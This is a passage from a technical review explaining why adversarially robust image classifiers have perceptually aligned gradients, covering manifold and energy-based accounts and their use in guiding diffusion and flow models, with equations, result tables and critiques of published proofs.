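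For a class score f, they compared the response to Gaussian noise u with the response to its off-manifold part alone, u_off = u − Pu:

ρ₁ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²].

A small ρ₁ means that the score is robust off the manifold relative to its overall sensitivity. They also measured how much of the gradient's squared length leaves the tangent space:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖².

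The two ratios are provably equal in the limit of small noise. For a small change u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f(x)·u. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the mean square of this difference is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². With only the off-manifold noise, it is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives ρ₂. In the linear example, both ratios are 0.9 before adversarial training and 0 after it.

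The theorem relates the gradient's direction to the function's sensitivity, but it holds for any smooth function, so it doesn't establish that adversarial training improves either. That is a separate hypothesis, which needs its own argument because adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues gave one for a related method that adds λ‖∇f(x)‖² to the loss. This penalty splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. To tell foxes from dogs, the score has to change somewhere along the manifold, so reducing the on-manifold part conflicts with fitting the labels. Training can reduce the off-manifold part with almost no effect on how well the model fits the labels. They did not prove this for deep networks and relied on experiments instead.

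### What a perfect classifier's gradient contains

Even if a gradient lies along the data manifold, it could still concern the lawn behind the fox. To find out what it ought to contain, Srinivas and colleagues considered the Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes the class probabilities from the true density p(x|i) of the images in each class i. If all classes are equally common, its gradient is

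∇ log p(i|x) = ∇ log p(x|i) − Σ_j p(j|x) ∇ log p(x|j).

The first term is the data score for class i, and the sum is an average of the data scores for all classes, weighted by p(j|x). Suppose the classes are cats and dogs, and both appear on the same lawns. Brightening a patch of lawn changes the log-density by the same amount for both classes. Since the weights add up to 1, the average equals the first term, so the two cancel and the gradient is zero on the lawn.

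The parts of an image that carry information about the label are the signal, and the rest is the distractor. Srinivas and colleagues prove in their second theorem that Bayes-optimal gradients lie on the signal manifold, assuming that each class's data score lies along the data manifold. The true densities are zero away from the manifold, which leaves the classifier undefined there, so they extend it using a slightly blurred version of the data distribution. Some datasets have no distractor. For example, in a dataset with a thousand varied classes, the background is often evidence for the label.

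To get from the signal to human perception they needed another hypothesis, that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. The toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is awkward for it. The Bayes-optimal log-odds there are

2.94 × (strong feature) + 0.06 × (sum of the weak features).

The 10,000 weak features all depend on the label, so they are part of the signal, and together they account for 81% of the gradient's squared length. If they were faint pixel patterns, a perfect classifier's gradient would look mostly like speckle, and L∞ adversarial training would make the gradient more legible by moving it away from the Bayes-optimal one. Whether robust training brings an image classifier's gradient closer to the Bayes-optimal one therefore depends on how much label information photographs contain in patterns too faint to see, which neither paper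 measured.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues applied gradient-norm penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths, to ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They then altered images by random steps of a fixed size, on or off the estimated manifold, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed.

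With little or no regularization, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than on it, which Srinivas and colleagues call weak robustness. As regularization increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity hardly changed, until the networks were both fairly accurate and relatively robust off the manifold. This is "Bayes-aligned" robustness. With still more regularization, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply with it, which is excessive robustness. All the training methods produced this sequence, as expected from the argument about competing penalties.

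On the toy distribution, the classifier goes through similar stages as the radius of the L∞ attack grows. Below 0.03 it still uses the weak features, and between 0.03 and 0.9 it uses only the strong one. Above 0.9 the adversarial loss is lowest with all weights at zero, so the classifier's output no longer depends on the input.

Srinivas and colleagues compared networks' gradients with the data score of a diffusion model to find out which networks had perceptually aligned gradients. A denoiser D that estimates the clean image behind a noisy one gives the score as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². They measured the similarity between gradient and score with LPIPS, a metric that compares the activations an ordinary image network produces for each picture and that agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the Bayes-aligned range and then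 fell. It also rose and fell on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. When viewed as images, the gradients had legible structure only in the middle of the range. A scorer used for guidance can therefore be too robust or not robust enough.

These experiments support the account, but they are less precise than the theorems. If a gradient had no preferred direction among the 3072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, small equal-sized steps on and off a 128-dimensional manifold would change the output equally, and about 96% of the gradient's squared length would be off the manifold. For half of it to be on the manifold, off-manifold steps would have to change the output only about a fifth as much as on-manifold steps. Lower sensitivity off the manifold than on it therefore shows that the gradient is better aligned with the manifold than a random direction would be, but most of the gradient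 could still point off the manifold.

The data score is also an imperfect target because it covers the whole picture, including the lawn, which a perfect classifier's gradient should leave out according to the second theorem. Srinivas and colleagues used it because they had no better stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient. One smaller experiment avoided the problem by placing a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit as a known distractor. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training increased the difference considerably.

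More recent work has applied the idea to model inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training data, such as a person's face, from a trained network. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), adversarial robustness predicts how much a network leaks this way. The gradients of adversarially trained face models traced eyes, noses, mouths and facial contours throughout the attack. The paper offers the signal manifold as a possible explanation. This evidence is consistent with that explanation but does not distinguish it from alternatives.

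### The density inside a classifier

Another account starts from the raw numbers that a classifier computes for each class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, observed that the same logits f(x)[y] can also define a joint density of images and labels,

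p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z,

where Z is an unknown constant that makes the total probability 1. In the language of energy-based models, where low energy means high density, the joint energy is E(x, y) = −f(x)[y]. Adding up the density over all labels gives the marginal energy of the image alone,

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]).

Z does not depend on the image, so it does not affect the input gradient. The ordinary classification loss, −log p(y|x), equals E(x, y) − E(x).

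Every classifier implies a density over images, but ordinary training does nothing to make that density resemble the data, because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, if a two-class network gives an image the logits 5 and 1, the probability of the first class is 98.2%. Logits of 15 and 11 give the same probability but make the implied density of the image about 22,000 times higher.

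A classifier implicitly defines a probability density over images, which can be trained directly to match the data. Training draws samples by starting from noise and repeatedly moving towards lower energy (higher density), adding a little fresh noise at each step. It then adjusts the weights to raise the energy of these samples and lower the energy of real images. Grathwohl and colleagues noted that adversarial training is similar, since it also uses gradients to create inputs and then adjusts the weights to counteract them.

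*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares the two procedures. Density training finds low-energy fakes and raises their energy, while adversarial training finds high-energy neighbours of real images and lowers theirs. Both should leave real images in a broad region of low joint energy. On CIFAR-10, attacks raised the joint energy throughout training and the weight updates lowered it again. Around an example image, the robust network's energy was lower and flatter than an ordinary network's. The ordinary network's energy was steep there and its low region lay elsewhere, so a search for lower energy would lead away from real images.

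Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by training classifiers on images with random noise, which should find high-energy neighbours less efficiently than an attack does. Classifiers trained with weak noise generated unrecognizable pictures. Those trained with noise three times as strong generated poor but recognizable pictures of cars, birds and ships, and had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

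### What the training leaves undetermined

The adversarial loss, like the ordinary one, depends on the logits only through the class probabilities. Adding the same function of the image to every logit changes neither loss, so neither loss determines the marginal energy. This fits Zhu and colleagues' observation that the effect of the weight updates on the marginal energy fluctuated around zero during adversarial training.

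*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives a common explanation of why robust gradients are trustworthy. It argues that under adversarial training, a classifier's gradients can't be altered without changing its loss, because the attack inside the adversarial loss depends on them. This is a good argument for the gradient of the log-probability near the training images, but it fails for the gradient of a single logit, because adding the same function of the image to every logit can change that gradient without changing the loss. This may do little harm in practice, since Zhu and colleagues found that following the logit alone gave better pictures than following the log-probability, though they judged this by eye.

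The marginal energy matters for guidance because the gradient of the log-probability has two parts,

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x, y) − ∇ log p(x).

The second part opposes the network's own estimate of the data score. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, measured the consequences in a non-robust network. Attacks designed only to make the correct label less probable produced images with lower marginal energy than real photographs, which means they were more probable under the network's implied density. Standard attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class raised the marginal energy. Adversarial examples therefore have high joint energy, but whether their marginal energy is high depends on the attack. Guidance towards a chosen class raises the probability the network assigns to that class, as an attack aimed at a chosen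 class does.

The same researchers found that the more robust a network was, the less an attack changed its marginal energy. This held for all the leading networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Where the marginal energy is nearly flat, the second part of the gradient is small, so the log-probability's gradient is close to the network's data score for the chosen class. That would help explain why robust gradients resemble a diffusion model's, but the evidence is a correlation.

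In a follow-up experiment, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (*Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, 2025) added a penalty that kept the energies of clean and attacked images close together. The penalty prevented two known failures in which a network loses robustness on new images as adversarial training continues. This strengthens the evidence linking marginal energy to robustness, but not to the legibility of gradients. They also found that robust classifiers used as image generators must trade off image quality against variety.

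*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on CIFAR-10. One was an ordinary classifier, one was adversarially trained, and one was trained with Grathwohl and colleagues' method as both a classifier and a density model. The paper found that adversarial training mainly closes a gap other than the one between the energies of generated and real images. If adversarial training amounted to density training, it would bring those energies together too.

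| Training | Mean energy difference between clean and attacked images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| Joint classifier and density | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| Adversarial | 1.46 | 55.08% |

The energies of generated images overlapped much more with those of real images under joint training than under adversarial training. Adversarial training adjusts the energy only within a small radius of real images, while density training also raises it at distant inputs to which the model wrongly assigns high probability.

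Evidence for the reverse, that learning a good density makes a model robust, is mixed. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that a density model with one energy function per class, built without adversarial training, withstood large L∞ attacks better than the network of Mądry and colleagues. But the density model classified only 49.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the 7.28% in the table shows that a density model can also be fragile.

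### Where the two accounts meet

The manifold account and the energy account use the same equation. The sum in the Bayes-optimal gradient equals ∇ log p(x), so both describe a classifier's gradient as the data score for one class minus the data score for all images. Srinivas and colleagues apply this equation to the true densities, while the energy account applies it to the densities that the logits define. This difference explains why the accounts seem to disagree about the subtracted term, which cancels the background in one and adds noise in the other. Both effects are possible because the term cancels the background only if the network's implied density is accurate.

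Both accounts also apply only locally, the off-manifold robustness theorem to small changes to a real image and the energy argument to inputs within the training radius. Neither explains why gradients stay useful over larger distances, such as the 40 units in the image synthesis of Santurkar and colleagues.

A network's gradients can lie along the data manifold at every photograph while the network still confidently assigns a vast number of other inputs to the same class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used gradient ascent from random noise to study a class's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3060 dimensions out of a possible 3072, compared with roughly 20 for photographs of one class.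 Across 18 networks, more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on why adversarial examples exist and propose superposition as the cause. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose the direction for "fox ear" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An image change that activates each of those features by only 0.2 then raises "fox ear" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. The gradient for "fox ear" would contain faint traces of all 50 features and look like noise, even though each trace comes from a feature the network represents.

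In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis had to measure overlap indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they took as a sign of less overlap. But activations might also be easier to reconstruct if a robust network had stopped using many weak features, as in the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. Distinguishing between these explanations would require directly changing the overlap in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing.

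## How does a robust classifier guide a diffusion model, and how much does it help?

When a robust classifier generates an image on its own, it has to supply everything beyond the starting image. In classifier guidance, a diffusion model turns noise into a plausible image over many small steps, and the classifier only has to push each step towards the chosen class.

### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

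Let x_t be a noisy image at step t of the diffusion process and y the class that someone wants. Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) p(y | x_t) / p(y).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since p(y) doesn't depend on the image, it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The left side is the data score for images of class y, which a diffusion model would need to generate only foxes. The right side is the data score for all images plus the input gradient of a classifier's log-probability. Adding the classifier's gradient can therefore turn a diffusion model of all photographs into a model of foxes without retraining.

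In practice people multiply the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale s:

∇ log p(x_t) + s ∇ log p(y | x_t).

This amounts to weighting each noisy image by p(y | x_t) raised to the power s. Suppose the classifier gives one image a 90% chance of being a fox and another a 50% chance. The first gets 1.8 times the weight of the second at s = 1, and about 10.5 times at s = 4. A high scale therefore favours images to which the classifier assigns a high probability of being the target class, and these tend to be clearer and less varied. When s is not 1, the weighted distributions at different noise levels don't generally belong to one noising process, so no exact theory describes the output, and researchers choose s by trying several values.

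To use the formula, one has to change how the diffusion model takes a step. The model draws each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. If log p(y | x) is roughly linear across the width of that Gaussian, with gradient g, then multiplying the Gaussian by p(y | x)^s gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and the mean μ + sΣg. The whole procedure is then:

1. Start from pure noise.
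2. Compute μ and Σ with the diffusion model.
3. Compute the gradient g of log p(y | x_t) with the classifier.
4. Draw the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and covariance Σ.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that the linear approximation requires the classifier's log-probability to have low curvature, which is hard to verify. A robust classifier may have an advantage here, apart from how its gradients look, because its output changes little over short distances.

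### Classifying noise

The formula uses p(y | x_t), the probability that a noisy image came from a picture of class y. For much of the process, x_t is mostly noise. When α_t is 0.01, for example, it is 0.1 times the picture plus 0.995 times the noise. A correct classifier would make low-confidence predictions for most such images, and its gradient would concern the few coarse features that remain visible. A classifier trained only on photographs can't be expected to work on these inputs, and following its gradient may just produce an adversarial perturbation.

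The classifier also needs to know the step number t, because a faint dark patch could be good evidence of an animal at a low noise level but chance at a high one. The standard version of classifier guidance comes from Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), who trained a classifier that takes t as an extra input. They added a random amount of noise to each training image and used the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x_t).

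Unlike the networks that turned photographs grainy, this "ordinary" guidance classifier was trained on noisy images. Such training makes a network's gradients somewhat more legible, though less so than adversarial training does. Comparing this classifier with a robust one therefore measures the benefit of adversarial training over training on noisy images, which could well be smaller than its benefit over training on clean images.

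### Attacking noisy images

Kawar and colleagues made that comparison. They took the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier and trained it from scratch on ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. For each training image they did the following:

1. Pick a random step t and add the matching amount of noise.
2. Attack the noisy image with PGD, using steps of size 0.083 and staying within an L2 distance of 0.5.
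3. Stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer, or after seven steps.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image, using the correct label.

Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on a heavily noised image could overwhelm a classifier that has barely begun to learn. An untrained classifier gets most images wrong before the attack begins, so it trains on unattacked images at first, and the attacks lengthen as it improves. At the noisiest steps, even a good classifier usually gets images wrong, so it should continue to train mostly on unattacked images there. Adversarial training should therefore act mainly at moderate and low noise.

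A picture of this size has 49,152 values, so pure noise has a typical length of about 222, more than 400 times the radius of 0.5.

The robust classifier's gradients had much less speckle and followed the visible parts of objects more closely than the ordinary classifier's. Kawar and colleagues also ran seven steps of targeted PGD on clean photographs, allowing changes of up to 100. The robust classifier's results looked more like the target class than the ordinary classifier's. They judged both comparisons by eye.

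### The gain on ImageNet

For the main test, they guided Dhariwal and Nichol's pre-trained diffusion model through 250 steps and generated 50,000 pictures, 50 for each class. They tried four guidance scales with the robust classifier and found that s = 1 worked best. For the ordinary classifier they used s = 0.5, which Dhariwal and Nichol had found best in a similar search.

| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
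|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance by the robust classifier lowers the FID by 3.06. Guidance by the ordinary classifier lowers it by 2.94, or 96% as much, so by this measure robustness adds little to the large benefit of guidance.

Ganz and Elad's touching up of finished images had lowered the same FID of 2.97 further, to 2.53 with a robust classifier and to 2.77 even with the ordinary guidance classifier. Either touching up is the better use of a classifier, or FID differences of this size are a poor measure of guidance quality. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because classifier gradients are suspected of improving the FID by acting on the Inception network.

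Kawar and colleagues took the best scale of 1 as a good sign, because theory singles out that value. But the theory concerns a diffusion model that knows nothing about classes, and theirs already received the class label as an input. Such a model estimates ∇ log p(x_t | y) by itself. If the model and the classifier were both exact, adding the classifier's gradient at scale s would give

∇ log p(x_t) + (1 + s) ∇ log p(y | x_t),

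which counts the evidence for the class more than once. The theoretically correct scale would then be 0. That guidance improves the FID anyway shows that the diffusion model alone is imperfect, and that some sharpening makes up for it. It doesn't show that the robust classifier's gradient has the right size.

The human survey is better evidence. Kawar and colleagues drew 200 class labels and generated two pictures for each from the same random seed, one with each classifier. They showed people each label with its two pictures in random order and asked which picture was more realistic and better matched the label. Between 19 and 36 people rated each pair. People favoured the robust classifier's picture in 40.4% of the 5,018 answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and they judged the two the same in the rest.

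The robust classifier won 123 of the 200 pairs, lost 63 and tied 14. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, even if each pair counts as a single observation. But most of the wins were narrow. When Kawar and colleagues required agreement from 80% of the people who had a preference, the robust classifier won 21.5% of the pairs, the ordinary one won 8.5%, and the other 70% were undecided. They also show a few pictures where the ordinary classifier did better, mostly in lighting, colour saturation and focus.

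The pictures made with the robust classifier used a guidance scale of 1, while those made with the ordinary classifier used 0.5. A higher scale makes individual pictures clearer but reduces variety, a loss people can't notice when they compare two pictures of one class. Some of their preference for the robust classifier's pictures may therefore come from the stronger guidance.

### Precision against recall

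Kawar and colleagues also measured precision and recall for both classifiers at the same scales, so the effect of robustness can be separated from that of guidance strength.

| Scale s | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
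| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The ordinary classifier's precision at s = 0.5 is 0.77 here and 0.78 in the main comparison, so differences of 0.01 mean nothing.

At the scales used in the survey, the robust classifier's precision is 0.82 and the ordinary one's is 0.77. Raising the ordinary classifier's scale to 1 would have closed more than half of that gap, but at that scale the robust classifier still has higher precision, and better recall as well.

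The robust classifier's benefit is clearest when the two classifiers are compared at equal precision. The ordinary classifier reaches a precision of 0.86 only at s = 4, where its recall has fallen to 0.37. The robust classifier reaches 0.86 at s = 2, with a recall of 0.47. At a precision of 0.77, the two barely differ. Robustness therefore improves the trade-off between clear pictures and varied ones, mainly when the guidance is strong.

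A robust classifier doesn't remove the trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Recall falls steadily as the guidance scale s increases for both classifiers, and the unguided model has the best recall of all. This happens because raising p(y | x_t) to a higher power concentrates the samples on typical members of the class, even if the classifier is perfect.

The effect almost disappears on CIFAR-10. Kawar and colleagues trained a small diffusion model that had an FID of 7.67 without guidance. The best result was 7.62 with an ordinary classifier and 7.58 with a robust one, both at s = 0.125. They chose the robust classifier from 15 combinations of attack size and number of attack steps. At s = 0.25, the 15 robust classifiers scored between 7.60 and 7.67, while the ordinary classifier scored 7.65, so a poorly chosen attack could cancel the benefit. The paper gives one FID for each setting,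 and without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether a difference of 0.04 is real.

The larger result comes from one diffusion model, on one dataset and at one resolution. Kawar and colleagues discuss classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without the class label, but they did not test their method against it, so we don't know which gives better pictures. They argue that a separate classifier is more flexible because one can add new classes without retraining the diffusion model, or put several classes in one picture by adding their gradients. That would be a reason to prefer classifier guidance in some applications even if its pictures were slightly worse.

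### A proof about the wrong gradient

Kawar and colleagues motivate their method with a proof that a classifier's gradients can change while its loss stays the same. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to the gradients that guidance uses.

Add the same function g(x) to every logit h_i(x). The probability of class i becomes

exp(h_i + g) / Σ_j exp(h_j + g) = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j),

because the factor exp(g) cancels. Every probability stays the same, and so do the loss and the accuracy. But the gradient of each logit has changed by ∇g, which can be anything. Kawar and colleagues conclude that ordinary training leaves a classifier's gradients unconstrained, while adversarial training constrains them through the attack.

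Guidance, however, follows the gradient of log p(y | x) rather than the gradient of a logit. The proof shows that the change leaves the loss, −log p(y | x), the same at every input, so the guiding gradient doesn't change either.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives an image the logits 3 and 1, so the classes have probabilities of 88% and 12%. Brightening one pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the second at a rate of 0.1. The log-probability of the first class then rises at a rate of 0.12 × (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.036. If we add a function with a slope of 50 to both logits, their slopes become 50.2 and 49.9, but the log-probability rises at the same rate because the difference between the slopes is still 0.3.

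Adding the same function to every logit doesn't change the attacked image that adversarial training finds, because the attack follows the gradient of the same loss. The adversarial loss doesn't change either. The addition is therefore harmless to guidance, and adversarial training does nothing to prevent it.

A sounder reason to distrust an ordinary classifier's gradients is that the cross-entropy loss depends on the classifier's outputs at the training images, but not directly on how steeply those outputs change around them.

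Consider a classifier for pictures of 128 × 128 pixels, whose values are stored as multiples of 1/255. For each of the 49,152 values v in a picture, add

0.001 × sin(2π × 255 × v)

to the "fox" logit and leave the other logits alone. The sine is zero at every multiple of 1/255, so the classifier gives every stored picture exactly the same probabilities as before. Its loss and accuracy on clean pictures can't reveal the change. But each sine has a slope of about 1.6 at those points. For a picture with a 50% chance of being a fox, the gradient of the log-probability gains 0.8 at every pixel value, which amounts to an instruction to brighten the whole picture. This time the guiding gradient really has changed.

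Training on noisy images helps only a little. Noise moves the pixel values off the multiples of 1/255, so the sines add a random error to the logit with a standard deviation of about 0.16, which barely affects the loss. But an attacker can raise every value of a clean picture by a quarter of one brightness level, which puts every sine at its peak. That change has an L2 size of only 0.22 and raises the "fox" logit by 49. An attack within a radius of 0.5 would find it, and adversarial training would strongly penalize it.

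Real networks may not learn anything like these sines. The example only shows that the training objective permits them, and that adversarial training closes a gap that noise only partly closes. In experiments by Kawar and colleagues, closing this gap modestly improved the pictures.

### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

Augustin and colleagues used a robust classifier to help explain other classifiers' decisions through counterfactual images. A counterfactual image is a realistic picture, as close as possible to a given photograph, that a classifier assigns to a different class. If a classifier labels a photograph as a cheetah, for instance, the counterfactual shows what would have to change for the label to become tiger. People usually most want to explain ordinary classifiers, because those are more accurate than robust ones.

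Augustin and colleagues add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, which preserves its rough layout. They then remove the noise with guidance that raises the target class's score and penalizes distance from the original photograph. Because the classifiers were not trained on noisy images, each one receives the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image. Even with this cleaner input, an ordinary classifier's gradients hardly changed the picture, although its confidence in the target class could rise to 99%.

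Their remedy is called cone projection. Let v be the gradient of the classifier under study and w the gradient of a robust classifier for the same target class, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the method uses w. Otherwise it moves w to the edge of a cone of 30° around v, where it points along

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w′.

Here w′ is the part of w perpendicular to v, scaled to length 1. A small step within 30° of v always raises the score of the classifier under study, so the result should be faithful to that classifier while the robust gradient supplies visible features. The researchers showed plausible counterfactuals for three accurate but non-robust ImageNet classifiers.

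It is unclear how much the classifier under study contributes to these pictures. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angles between the two classifiers' gradients while generating 100 images. About 97.7% of the pairs were more than 60° apart, so the method nearly always has to project. Two random directions in a space of 196,608 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so we would expect roughly this result if the gradients had little in common. When Farid and colleagues removed the classifier under study and guided with the robust one alone, the pictures looked much the same.

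If the two gradients are at right angles, then w′ is just w, and u gets 75% of its squared length from the ordinary classifier and 25% from the robust one. Yet over a full run, the robust classifier's smaller contributions added up to tiger stripes, while the ordinary classifier's apparently left little visible trace. This counts against cone projection as a way to explain the ordinary classifier, but it suggests that a robust classifier can guide a diffusion model even when it supplies the smaller part of the gradient. The evidence is a set of example pictures, not a measurement across many images.

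*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested the method more systematically, on 300 photographs and seven classifiers, one of which had random weights. For the most closely related pairs of classes, the ordinary classifiers AlexNet, Swin and ConvNeXt assigned between 90% and 99% of the altered pictures to the target class, but a fourth ordinary classifier, SimCLR, assigned only 45%. The classifier with random weights assigned 0%. Although a small step within the cone raises a classifier's score, many such steps evidently don't always change the class it predicts.

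Augustin and colleagues also guided the diffusion model with a robust classifier alone, without projection, and compared the results with pictures made by direct gradient ascent on the photograph. Both methods used the same classifier, so the comparison measures what the diffusion model adds.

| Measure | Diffusion with robust guidance | Direct ascent on the robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 |
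| Classifier's mean confidence in the target class | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| Mean L2 size of the change | 48 | 26 |
| Pictures with meaningful changes, according to raters | 62.0% | 48.4% |
| Realistic pictures, according to raters | 34.7% | 24.6% |
| Pictures with subtle changes, according to raters | 45.0% | 50.6% |

The classifier was about equally confident in both sets of pictures, but the 20 raters found the guided ones more realistic and their changes more meaningful. Raters still found only about a third of the guided pictures realistic. The guided pictures were almost twice as far from the originals, so the larger changes may explain part of the difference in ratings.

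### Steering a flow back on course

In all these examples, the classifier's classes were kinds of objects. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* instead uses a robust classifier to recognize a generator's mistakes.

The generator is a flow model, a relative of the diffusion model. It learns a velocity for every noisy image at every time between 0 and 1, and generates a picture by following these velocities from noise at time 0 to an image at time 1. The path involves no randomness after the start, so the model can also follow it backwards from a real photograph. Running the model forwards from any intermediate image on this backward path leads back to the photograph. The intermediate images the model produces from fresh noise differ slightly from those on backward paths, because the model is imperfect.

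The researchers adversarially trained a classifier to tell these two kinds of intermediate image apart at each time, and added a training term for gradient alignment. For this term, they added a little noise to a backward-path image and trained the classifier's gradient to point back towards the version without the added noise, which is close to what a denoiser learns. During generation, they occasionally followed the classifier's gradient towards the class "on a path to a real photograph".

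Experiments on CIFAR-10 compared the classifier with a small score model trained to estimate the data score of the backward-path images. Each method's compute is measured by the number of network evaluations it uses, and a classifier correction counts as two because it needs a gradient.

| Method | Evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Flow model alone | 40 | 4.34 |
| Flow model alone, more steps | 52 | 3.59 |
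| Flow model alone, more steps | 60 | 3.47 |
| One classifier correction | 42 | 3.57 |
| Five classifier corrections | 50 | 3.47 |
| One score-model correction | 41 | 3.45 |
| Eleven score-model corrections | 51 | 3.37 |

A single classifier correction lowers the FID from 4.34 to 3.57. Running the flow model for longer gives much of the same improvement, since it reaches 3.47 on its own with 60 evaluations. Five corrections reach the same FID with 50 evaluations, so the classifier saves about a sixth of the evaluations but requires training a second network. The researchers chose the correction size that gave the best FID, which slightly favours the corrected versions.

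The paper's experiments support adversarial training better than the argument it repeats about adding one function to all the logits. That argument doesn't apply to its classifier, which has a single output, because adding a function to that output would change both the probabilities and the loss. In the experiments, further corrections improved the FID inconsistently without adversarial training, which the researchers attributed to unstable gradients. Without gradient alignment, the gradients were small and further corrections did not help. Robustness was therefore useful, but not sufficient without a term that directly trained the direction of the gradient.

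The score model did slightly better than the classifier, even though it was never trained on images from the forward path. It also worked equally well with a second flow model, for which the classifier's corrections were less effective. The later experiments on 64 × 64 ImageNet images therefore used only the score model.

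## Can usable guidance gradients be had without adversarial training?

Adversarial training can improve a classifier's gradients, but it takes a lot of compute. A seven-step attack needs seven extra gradient computations for every training image. Robust classifiers are also usually less accurate on clean images. In the experiments of Kawar and colleagues, the gain over a classifier trained on noisy images was modest, so a method that uses less compute would need only a modest improvement to match it.

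### Training on noisy images

In theory, ordinary training on noisy images should be enough. Many clean photographs could lie behind a noisy image x_t. Let E[x₀ | x_t] be their average, weighted by how probable each one is, and let E[x₀ | x_t, y] be the average of those in class y alone. If a classifier has learned p(y | x_t) perfectly, its gradient is

∇ log p(y | x_t) = √α_t / (1 − α_t) · ( E[x₀ | x_t, y] − E[x₀ | x_t] ).

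For the class "fox", this gradient is the difference you get by subtracting the average plausible image from the average plausible fox image, times a scalar. Neither average contains speckle specific to one network.

A real classifier only approximates p(y | x_t), so its slopes can still be wrong. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect gentler slopes anyway. It proves that if a loss never exceeds C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes by at most about 0.8C/σ per unit of distance. The limit is 0.8C at σ = 1 and 8C at σ = 0.1, so the guarantee is weakest in the last steps, when fine detail appears. The proof also assumes a fixed loss averaged over noise. Training a classifier on noisy images doesn't average its output, so the result doesn't strictly apply to the guiding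 classifier.

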